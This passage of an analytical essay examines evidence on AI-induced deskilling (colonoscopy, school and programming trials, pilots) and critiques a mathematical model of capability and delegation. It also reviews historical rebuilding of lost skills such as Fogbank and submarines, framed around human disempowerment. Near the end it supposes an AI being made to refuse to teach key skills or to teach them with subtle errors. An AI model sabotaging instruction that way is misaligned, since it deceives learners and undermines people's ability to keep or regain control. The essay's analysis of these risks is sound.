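Two patterns in the data also suggest that lost skill isn't the whole explanation. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the software made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The drop in unaided detection was also concentrated among the doctors who had been doing best. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is small enough to be due to chance. Groups with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next, even if nothing has happened to them.

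If the doctors did get worse, they may have lost focus rather than knowledge. They did nearly half of their examinations in the second period unaided, which is a lot of practice, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it. A lapse of attention could end within days of the software's removal, whereas forgotten knowledge has to be learned again.

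### Students and programmers

Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing patients, though most of them study people who are learning something, not experts who already know it.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a chat program based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a tutoring version of the program. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the solutions and common mistakes, and it gave hints instead of answers.

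The plain version raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, while those with the tutor scored about the same as the book group. The plain version was right only about half the time when asked for an answer, but Bastani and colleagues found that its mistakes weren't the main cause of the lower exam scores. Pupils had relied on it instead of working through the problems themselves, and they thought they had learned as much as anyone else.

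Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers. They asked 52 people, most with at least seven years of coding experience, to complete two tasks in an unfamiliar programming library within 35 minutes. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need most to check an AI system's work. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

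How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average scores were 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and 24% to 39% in the three where they left more of the thinking to the AI. But people chose their own approach, and those who wanted to learn may have been better programmers to begin with.

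The largest of these trials tested a much simpler skill, solving fraction problems. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some online participants an AI assistant, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped more of them than participants who had never had the assistant, who solved 74%.

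That gap was partly an artefact of an exclusion rule. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not weak participants who had got their answers from the assistant. When they repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, and ten minutes with an assistant is very unlikely to make an adult forget fractions, so most of the remaining gap probably reflects less effort or less practice.

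AI assistance doesn't always reduce unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that after they adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell.

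The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that AI harms learning when it replaces the learner's thinking and can help when it prompts the learner to think more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this with an experiment on logic puzzles, in which how much people kept reasoning independently predicted their later performance without AI better than how often they asked the AI for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that users share control over this with designers, because users choose what kind of help to request.

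Failing to learn a skill may contribute more to human disempowerment than forgetting one. A rusty expert has something to build on and can still teach. If a whole generation of programmers never learns to find errors, the skill disappears when the older generation retires, even though no one has forgotten it.

### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for much longer than doctors or programmers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the controls well, although few regularly practised flying with both the autopilot and the guidance display off.

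The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none had practised it recently. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. When Casner and colleagues secretly introduced a faulty altimeter, 12 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

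Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that people can preserve some skill by closely following what the automation does. But nobody had tested these pilots before they relied on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. The sample was also small. If six of 16 pilots make a mistake, the true share among all such pilots could plausibly be from 15% to 65%.

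Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila. He studied a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Recovery is still unmeasured

Neither these AI studies nor the study of pilots measured how quickly people regained their skills after they stopped using the technology. Bastani and colleagues held each exam in the same session as the practice. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes, as did Liu and colleagues. Barcaui's 45-day test suggests that a deficit can last, but a single later test can't show how much practice it would take to remove it. The Polish centres kept using their software on alternate days throughout the study.

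*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lists recovery time among the things researchers still need to measure. It proposes giving a tool to teams in random order, so that at any date some teams have it and others don't. It also proposes separately assigning some people to extra training to see whether that prevents a decline.

A study of recovery needn't be large. If a hospital where unaided detection had fallen to 22.4% withdrew its AI altogether, about 820 examinations before a retraining period and 820 after it would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a return to 28.4%. The four Polish centres did almost that many in three months. A more likely obstacle is that the hospital would have to withhold a useful tool from its patients. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling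 right now".

### A model of capability and delegation

Without measurements, claims that lost skills can't be recovered rely on theory. The most explicit theory is the model in *The enrichment paradox*, the March 2026 paper by Park and colleagues. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1. *H* is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks people hand to AI. Capability changes according to

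dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign represents learning. It depends on the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and on how much they already know, because skills build on other skills. The factor 1 − *H* slows learning as people approach mastery, and α sets the overall speed. The small number ε, usually 0.01, stands for what people could still learn from books, records or training programmes if nobody had the skill. The part after the minus sign represents forgetting, and β sets its speed.

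With the paper's simulation values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people with a capability of 0.8 who delegate half their tasks gain about 0.004 per unit of time from practice and lose 0.012 from disuse, so their capability falls.

Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse, and γ measures how sensitive they are to this difference. The last part is social pressure, which grows with the average level of delegation, D̄.

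As long as *K* is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes. In one, people keep full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0). They are better than the AI, so anyone who starts delegating has a reason to stop. In the other, people have no capability and delegate everything (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). They are worse than the AI, so they have no reason to stop, and they don't get the practice they would need to become better than it. A dividing line separates populations that drift towards autonomy from those that drift towards dependence.

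### Where the 0.85 threshold comes from

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people who follow these rules with some randomness, and varied the AI's capability, *K*. When *K* was below 0.80, people ended with a capability above 0.80. At 0.85 they ended with 0.59, at 0.90 with 0.16 and at 0.95 with 0.05. The fall was steepest at a *K* of about 0.85, so Park and colleagues treat that value as a critical threshold, beyond which a slightly better AI leads to a collapse of human skill.

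In the equations alone, the autonomous outcome remains stable until *K* = 1. The lower threshold of 0.85 comes from the randomness, which pushes individuals across the dividing line before *K* reaches 1. It may also depend on where the simulated people start, with a capability of about 0.8 and a tenth of their tasks delegated, because the model has two stable outcomes and the starting point helps determine which one people reach.

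Measuring *K* is difficult too. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on four benchmarks, such as medical licensing and bar exams, by the score of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They treat these ratios as upper bounds, and a model can pass the bar exam long before it can run a law firm. If exam scores were the right measure, most skilled work would have been past the threshold for over three years. Newer models have presumably reached 1 on this measure, the value at which dependence is the only stable outcome in the equations.

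The paper describes the threshold as a "model-derived hypothesis". According to the paper, existing evidence supports its rates of forgetting but not the two stable outcomes or the sudden collapse.

Even the evidence for the rates of forgetting is thin. Park and colleagues took the 21% relative drop in the colonoscopy study and calculated the β that would produce it in twelve weeks. They treated the share of pilots who failed a task as the fraction of skill that pilots had lost, although nobody had measured those pilots' earlier performance. The formula they fitted includes forgetting but not learning, so it can match any single drop and can't be used to estimate α.

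The model also fits mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 well, using only three parameters and treating internet use as a proxy for delegation. This gives some support to the idea that scores rise or fall with technology use, although many other things changed in schools over those two decades. No country in the data gave up the internet, so the data can't show whether scores would recover if one did.

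In one passage, the paper cites the Turkish trial as preliminary support for its account of recovery, claiming that pupils who kept some practice "recovered fully" while those who delegated completely had lasting deficits. The trial can't show this, because pupils with the tutor didn't do significantly worse in the first place, and the trial didn't follow the others to see whether their deficits lasted.

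### Compulsory practice

If disuse destroys skill, a government or employer could require people to do some of their work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated such rules with an AI of capability 0.9.

| Share of work done without AI by rule | Final capability | Share of starting capability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.218 | 27% |
| 20% | 0.305 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.418 | 52% |
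| 40% | 0.528 | 66% |

The paper highlights the 20% rule, equal to one day a week without AI, which preserves 92% more capability than no rule. But capability without a rule is so low that people under the 20% rule still end with only 0.305, well short of the 0.5 that the paper uses as its mark of resilience. Only the 40% rule, equal to two days a week without AI, raises them above 0.5.

The right amount of practice also depends on quantities that nobody knows. If delegation stays at a fixed level and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles where learning balances forgetting, at

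H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

In the simulation, AI can take over about 70% of tasks. A 30% practice rule then leaves 49% of tasks delegated, and the formula gives a capability of 0.42, almost exactly the simulation's result. If AI could do every task, the same rule would leave 70% delegated, and capability would fall almost to zero. Even a 40% rule would leave capability below 0.2. But if people learned ten times as fast as in the simulation, practicing one day a week would keep capability at 0.76, even if AI could do every task.

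Outages could give people the practice without a rule. In another set of simulations, AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time left people with 2.7 times as much capability as perfectly reliable AI. A dependable system may therefore leave its users less prepared for a failure.

What people practise matters as well as how much. Some pilots in the simulator study had practised responding to instrument failures during their regular training, but they handled the hidden failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures. A weekly day without AI might likewise preserve routine skills but leave people unable to deal with an emergency.

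### How long recovery takes in the model

Park and colleagues' own equation contradicts their claims that the dependent outcome is near-absorbing and that recovery from it would be orders of magnitude slower than the original loss.

Suppose that people have lost all capability and then stop delegating completely, so *D* stays at zero. The forgetting term vanishes, which leaves dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Solving this for the time it takes capability to rise from 0 to 0.5 gives

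t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α. Because ε appears inside a logarithm, making it much smaller adds only a modest delay. Halving α doubles the wait. The table gives the time to reach half of full capability for several values of ε and α.

| Learning rate α | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 138 | 184 |
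| 0.013 | 352 | 531 | 708 |

Reducing the remaining skill a hundredfold only doubles the recovery time, because each person who regains some skill makes further gains easier. Capability therefore grows roughly exponentially until it is no longer scarce. If everyone had to learn separately from damaged manuals, the assumption that learners help each other would fail and recovery could be far slower.

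The paper gives several recovery times that differ enormously, and the formula helps explain why.

| Figure in the paper | Assumptions that reproduce it |
|---|---|
| 28.0 units | α = 0.05, ε = 0.25, starting from H = 0.01 |
| 77.8 units | α = 0.05, ε = 0.01, starting from H = 0.01 |
| About 2,000 units | 1/(αε), as if learning never sped up |
| "Centuries" | α = 0.013 per year and a start from zero would give about 350 years |

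The figure of 2,000 is a mistake, and the correct answer under the same assumptions is 92. The mistaken figure is based on the pace at the very start of recovery, when capability grows by 0.0005 per unit of time. At that constant pace, people would need 2,000 units to reach full capability, or 1,000 to reach half. But they learn about ten times as fast once they have regained a tenth of their capability, and about 25 times as fast once they have regained half.

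The claim that recovery would take centuries is harder to dismiss, because it uses a learning rate of 0.013, which Park and colleagues estimated from the school scores. But that rate describes how slowly national averages in mathematics rise, and a country that urgently needed to retrain its power engineers could probably do so faster. The paper also claims that a society would need centuries to recover after delegating for just a decade. With the rates fitted to the school scores, however, a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4%, which people could regain in roughly eight years.

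At the values used in the simulations, capability recovers faster than it is lost. Under full delegation, it falls from 0.5 to 0.01 in 130 time units, and it climbs back in 78 once delegation stops.

None of this shows that real recovery would be quick. In the calculations for doctors, pupils and pilots, Park and colleagues set the learning rate, α, to 1.0 by convention. Taken literally in the colonoscopy case, where the unit of time is a week, that value would mean that doctors who had lost all their skill would regain half of it in five weeks. The model allows recovery to take anywhere from weeks to centuries, depending on the learning rate, which no study of deskilling has measured. Institutions that had to rebuild lost abilities offer better evidence than the model about how long recovery takes.

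### Who can lower delegation

These recovery times all assume that delegation falls to zero and stays there. In the model, the loss of capability is strictly irreversible only if people delegate everything, because the learning term is then zero for any values of α and ε.

Partly reducing delegation may not be enough either. Capability can grow from a very low level only if learning outpaces forgetting, which requires *D* to be below α/(α + β), or 62.5% with the simulation's values. Above that threshold, people would practise for years and remain close to where they started. With half of all tasks delegated, they would recover only to a capability of about 0.4.

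Somebody also has to keep delegation down. In the second equation, delegation grows whenever the AI is better than people, and people who have just begun to relearn a skill are much worse at it than the AI. If each firm or hospital could choose freely, competitive pressure would lead most of them back to the AI. With an AI of capability 0.9, people would have to keep delegation down for about 135 units before they matched it, longer than the 92 it takes to get halfway. They might never match a more capable AI, and would then need a permanent practice rule.

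Two hypothetical populations show how much this matters. The first has lost the skill entirely but can decide how much work to give to AI, and stops delegating. The second still has half of its capability, but whoever controls its institutions insists that AI do all the work. With the simulation's values, the first population overtakes the second after about 51 units of time. After 92 units, the first is halfway to full competence, while the second has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03.

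Loss of skill therefore slows a return to power, but control over delegation decides whether that return can begin. A dominant side that decides who does the work can keep people from regaining the ability to run things without AI just by continuing to give every task to machines, without banning anything. So that ability is not the separate condition it seemed to be in the thesis about permanence. If the machines fail, however, delegation drops whether anyone wants it to or not, and people start to relearn when the hospitals and the power grid are already in trouble.

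People could also practise outside their jobs. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain the cognitive skills of flying, and a retired engineer can teach a class without access to a power station. The model leaves out such practice because it counts only the tasks people actually perform. A population that had lost control of its workplaces might preserve a good deal of knowledge this way, unless the dominant side closed the schools and simulators too.

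## Rebuilding capabilities that were lost: historical cases

Governments have several times had to recover an ability they had let lapse, and auditors have recorded how long it took and what went wrong. The best-documented cases are in nuclear weapons, submarines and power stations, where few people can do the work and the public usually pays for it. People relearned the skills in these cases, but mostly late and at a much higher cost than planned.

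### Fogbank

The W76 warhead, which US submarines carry, contains a classified material called Fogbank. The United States made it in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

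The NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning how to make Fogbank. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches were found to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix the problem in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008. The NNSA says it has produced Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The problems cost $69 million, not counting the new plant. Of that, $24 million was spent keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, including maintaining its technicians' skills.

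Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the faulty batches in a 2009 article titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The modern process cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the original process had, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original makers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so chemists had to discover this for the first time, and better records or more retired experts might not have helped.

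Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the loss of Fogbank was used to justify designing new warheads, when the problem needed only some emphasis on restarting production. The audit partly supports this. The W76 programme manager had no authority over the new plant's construction and couldn't settle a dispute about its safety rules. The plant's late opening accounts almost exactly for the warhead's delay. The agency had also dropped plans for a substitute material in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

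The NNSA didn't have to relearn anything for another weapon, the B61 bomb. It couldn't make a substitute for a material it no longer produced, so it reused the original material from retired bombs after the military relaxed a requirement. A stock of another material, binary alloy, lasted the United States two decades. The NNSA approved new production only in November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Stocks like these can delay the need to resume production, but services such as surgery and air traffic control can't be stockpiled.

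### Plutonium pits

The core of a nuclear weapon is a plutonium *pit*. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reports that the United States could make more than a thousand a year during the Cold War, until its plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado shut in 1989. In 1996 the Department of Energy decided that Los Alamos should make small numbers of pits. The laboratory finished its first pit for the stockpile in 2007, reached a capacity of ten a year, and stopped in 2012 when it had made as many as the government then needed.

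The United States then had to restart production of plutonium pits. US law now requires a capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030, and in April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, *EnergySec*). A second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, should be complete by September 2035 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). Its main building alone will cost $23.5 billion, according to *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). In 2023, GAO had identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in costs for both sites combined.

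Lost skill explains only part of this. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) attributes overruns across the NNSA's construction projects to management, suppliers and the price of inputs. The United States also had thousands of old pits, so it could wait for new ones. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that it still can. During the Second World War, Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb just over two years after opening, with no earlier experience and far looser safety rules. Rebuilding the ability took much longer than inventing it, which suggests that urgency matters at least as much as retained skill.

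But urgency can speed up rebuilding only so much. In 2022 the head of US Strategic Command testified that no amount of money would let the National Nuclear Security Administration produce 80 plutonium pits a year by 2030.

### Submarines and reactors

*Learning from Experience* (RAND, 2011) examines Britain's Astute submarine program. When the government signed the contract in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since British engineers designed the previous class, the Vanguard. The workforce at the Barrow shipyard had shrunk from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers had left the business. Work on surface ships had kept some people employed but gave them little practice at building submarines, which is harder. The Ministry of Defence also cut its team at the yard from 50 people to four and gave responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine.

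By August 2002 Britain's Astute submarine programme was more than three years late. The ministry then turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the programme, most of them working from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software and taught the yard newer building methods, and one of them became the project's director. In 2009 official auditors reported that the contract was 53% (£1.35 billion) over its original price and the first boat was 57 months behind schedule. The navy commissioned that boat, HMS Astute, in August 2010.

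RAND also blames unfamiliar software, a badly designed contract and repeated changes of ownership, so the lapse in practice can't explain the whole overrun. Some of the missing expertise was still in the country. Dockyard staff in Plymouth refuelled and repaired the navy's nuclear submarines, but they worked for a different company and nobody brought them in to help test the new boat.

Britain later paid to avoid a second gap by slowing the building of the remaining boats so that the yard wouldn't run out of work before the next class. This added £200 million to the cost, according to DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy Faces Shortage of Attack Submarines*. If a second gap risked another overrun of £1.35 billion, the slowdown would be worth the money as long as it cut that risk by at least 15 percentage points. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues,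 2005) had recommended keeping a core of designers employed through slack periods for the same reason.

The French nuclear power industry had a similar experience. The utility EDF began building a reactor at Civaux in 1991 and didn't start another in France until December 2007, at Flamanville. It expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, by which time EDF's estimate of the construction cost had risen to €13.2 billion. Jean-Martin Folz, a former car industry executive who investigated the project in 2019, blamed an unrealistic plan, an unfinished design and a general loss of skills, especially in welding. Two reactors of the same type at Taishan in China, which had never stopped building reactors, took about nine years each. That is consistent with lost skills contributing to the delay at Flamanville, although the Chinese builders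 could also learn from earlier mistakes in Europe.

| What people had to relearn | Gap before rebuilding began | Time until it worked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making Fogbank | 10 to 20 years | 8 years | $69 million above plan |
| Making pits for the stockpile | 7 years | 11 years for the first | At least $18–24 billion for 80 a year |
| Building nuclear submarines | Almost 20 years since the last design | 13 years | £1.35 billion above plan |
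| Building reactors in France | 16 years | 17 years | €10 billion above plan |

Even a practised team would have needed several years for most of this work, so lost skill added less time than the table suggests. The choice of cases also biases the table in both directions, because auditors rarely write about abilities that came back easily and the table omits abilities that nobody tried to recover.

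Delays of this length could matter greatly to people who have only a brief opportunity to regain power. Suppose an opportunity has a 2% probability of arising each year and, once it exists, a 20% probability of disappearing each year. If people need two years to relearn enough to use it, 64% of opportunities last long enough. If they need ten years, only 11% do, and the exit rate is about 0.2% a year, compared with 2% if they could act immediately.

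### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered a general explanation for such troubles in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). *Tacit knowledge* is what people know how to do but haven't put into words, such as a welder's feel for a good joint. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that their computer programs were only approximations, and that learning when to trust them took years of working with experienced colleagues. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the documents would survive, but this judgement would be lost when the designers died. Nuclear weapons would then be partly *uninvented*. People could build them again, but doing so would be more like inventing them a second time than following a recipe.

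Even countries with good information about the atomic bomb needed years to build one. Soviet scientists had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and British scientists had helped to design it at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union took four years from the end of the war to its first test, and Britain took seven.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The argument is also weakened by an American experiment in the 1960s, in which three young physicists with no experience of weapons work produced a credible bomb design from public sources in under three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that much of the tacit knowledge is in making and testing a bomb, which a paper design leaves out.

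Fogbank supports that reply, since the trouble came in production. But it also shows that people can replace lost know-how with better science. When the NNSA considered a substitute in 2000, its computer models weren't good enough to show that it would work the same way as Fogbank. By 2007 the models had improved enough to make the substitute a serious option, even though the people who knew the old process had gone. Weapons laboratories now also try to preserve what their staff know, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a research centre and new training methods for this purpose. So "uninvented" seems right if it means recovery takes years and some rediscovery, but these cases don't show that a technically advanced society would lose such an ability for good.

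### Tasmania

The best-known claim of a lasting loss concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had simpler tools than people on the mainland, and the archaeological record suggests that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate more fish. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost these skills because their population was too small to maintain them.

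In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners end up better than their teacher. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The larger the population, the better its best learner is likely to be. Skill grows only if the population *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it declines. When α is eight times β, sustaining a skill takes about 1,700 people. A harder skill, with α nine times β, takes about 4,600, slightly more than Tasmania had.

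Critics dispute both the model and the facts. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of a people's tools depends more on how risky it is to find food than on population size. Tasmanians had seals, shellfish and wallabies, so they may have given up fishing because it wasn't worth the trouble. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that evidence from other societies doesn't show the link between population and tool complexity that the model predicts, and that few people learn by copying the single best practitioner. Henrich and his supporters point to laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at retaining the ability to do complicated tasks. These experiments show that the mechanism is possible but can't establish whether it operated in Tasmania.

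If the model applies to modern skills at all, *N* is the number of people who practise the skill, which may be tiny even in a large country. A nation of 60 million might have only a few hundred people who can design a submarine's reactor. Writing makes up for much of this shortage, since a learner can study the best work of earlier generations. Contact with other countries helps too, and Tasmania had neither.

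### What the rebuilders had

Surviving experts helped in most of these cases, but they are available for only a few decades. If a profession's members are spread evenly between ages 25 and 65 and it stops training new ones, half will have retired after 20 years and all after 40. People who had depended on AI for ten years could therefore still find experts to teach them, but their grandchildren could not.

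*Records* would probably be plentiful, because AI systems can log everything they do, but the logs would describe how machines do the work. If a system balanced a power grid by reacting to thousands of sensors within milliseconds, its logs would contain little that a human operator could use, and engineers might have to redesign the grid before people could run it. Records can also omit details that the people who wrote them didn't know were important, as the old Fogbank records would have.

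Britain recovered with help from allies who still had the skill. This is the condition most likely to fail if AI takes over the same work everywhere, because no company like Electric Boat would still have people who could help. One country that kept its own engineers in practice could make a large difference to all the others, if it were free to help.

The people who rebuilt lost capabilities in these cases had money and a working economy throughout. The Los Alamos chemists who found the missing impurity had laboratories, instruments and electricity. An AI-dependent society might have to relearn medicine, logistics and power engineering at the same time, and each depends on the others.

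*Authority to order the work* may matter most. In each of the four modern cases, a government or a company it backed decided to rebuild, and nobody stronger wanted it to fail. Even so, divided authority caused long delays, as it did for the W76 manager. These cases are therefore poor evidence about people who would have to relearn against the wishes of whoever controls their institutions. A closer parallel is German-occupied Poland, where teachers ran secret secondary schools and university courses throughout the Second World War, although the occupiers punished this severely. The teachers preserved a good deal of knowledge without any authority. But they were passing on skills they still had, the occupation ended within six years, and the occupiers had no AI that could watch every home.

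### AI as the teacher

AI could make up for several of these missing conditions. If AI systems do the work well, they still have the skill, and a capable AI tutor could teach it to millions of people at once, long after the last human expert had retired. The Turkish school trial suggests that the tutor should give hints instead of answers. AI could also interview experts before they retire, and it might find a hidden cause like the Fogbank impurity sooner than people would.

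It couldn't teach some things by conversation alone. A welder needs metal and a torch, and a surgeon needs patients or a good simulator, so learners would also need access to workshops and hospitals.

The larger problem is that whoever controls the AI decides what it may teach. Developers already train their models to refuse to explain how to make certain weapons, and whoever controls the AI could train it to refuse to teach power engineering or computer security too. They could also have it teach a skill with small errors that beginners would struggle to notice until they tried to use it. If people had to switch the AI off because it had become dangerous, they would lose its lessons just when they needed them. Keeping copies of capable models on computers owned by many people would reduce these risks, as long as the owners could keep the computers running. It would be safer still for people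 to learn these skills while they are in control.

Competition discourages countries from giving up AI to relearn lost skills. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and one does so for ten years. If its economy grows by 3% a year and its rival's by 8%, the rival's will be about 60% larger at the end. Few governments would accept this, and one that did might become too weak to protect what it had relearned.

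A country can preserve a skill without giving up AI altogether. If it kept one in twenty specialists working by hand, it would lose at most 5% of their output, and those specialists could train others in an emergency. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* similarly advises the US Navy to employ more designers than it currently needs. But such a reserve looks wasteful in every year without an emergency. The NNSA had a small reserve of this kind at its Fogbank pilot plant, where staff could practise while builders worked on the new facility. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because the agency had moved the money to programmes that seemed more urgent.
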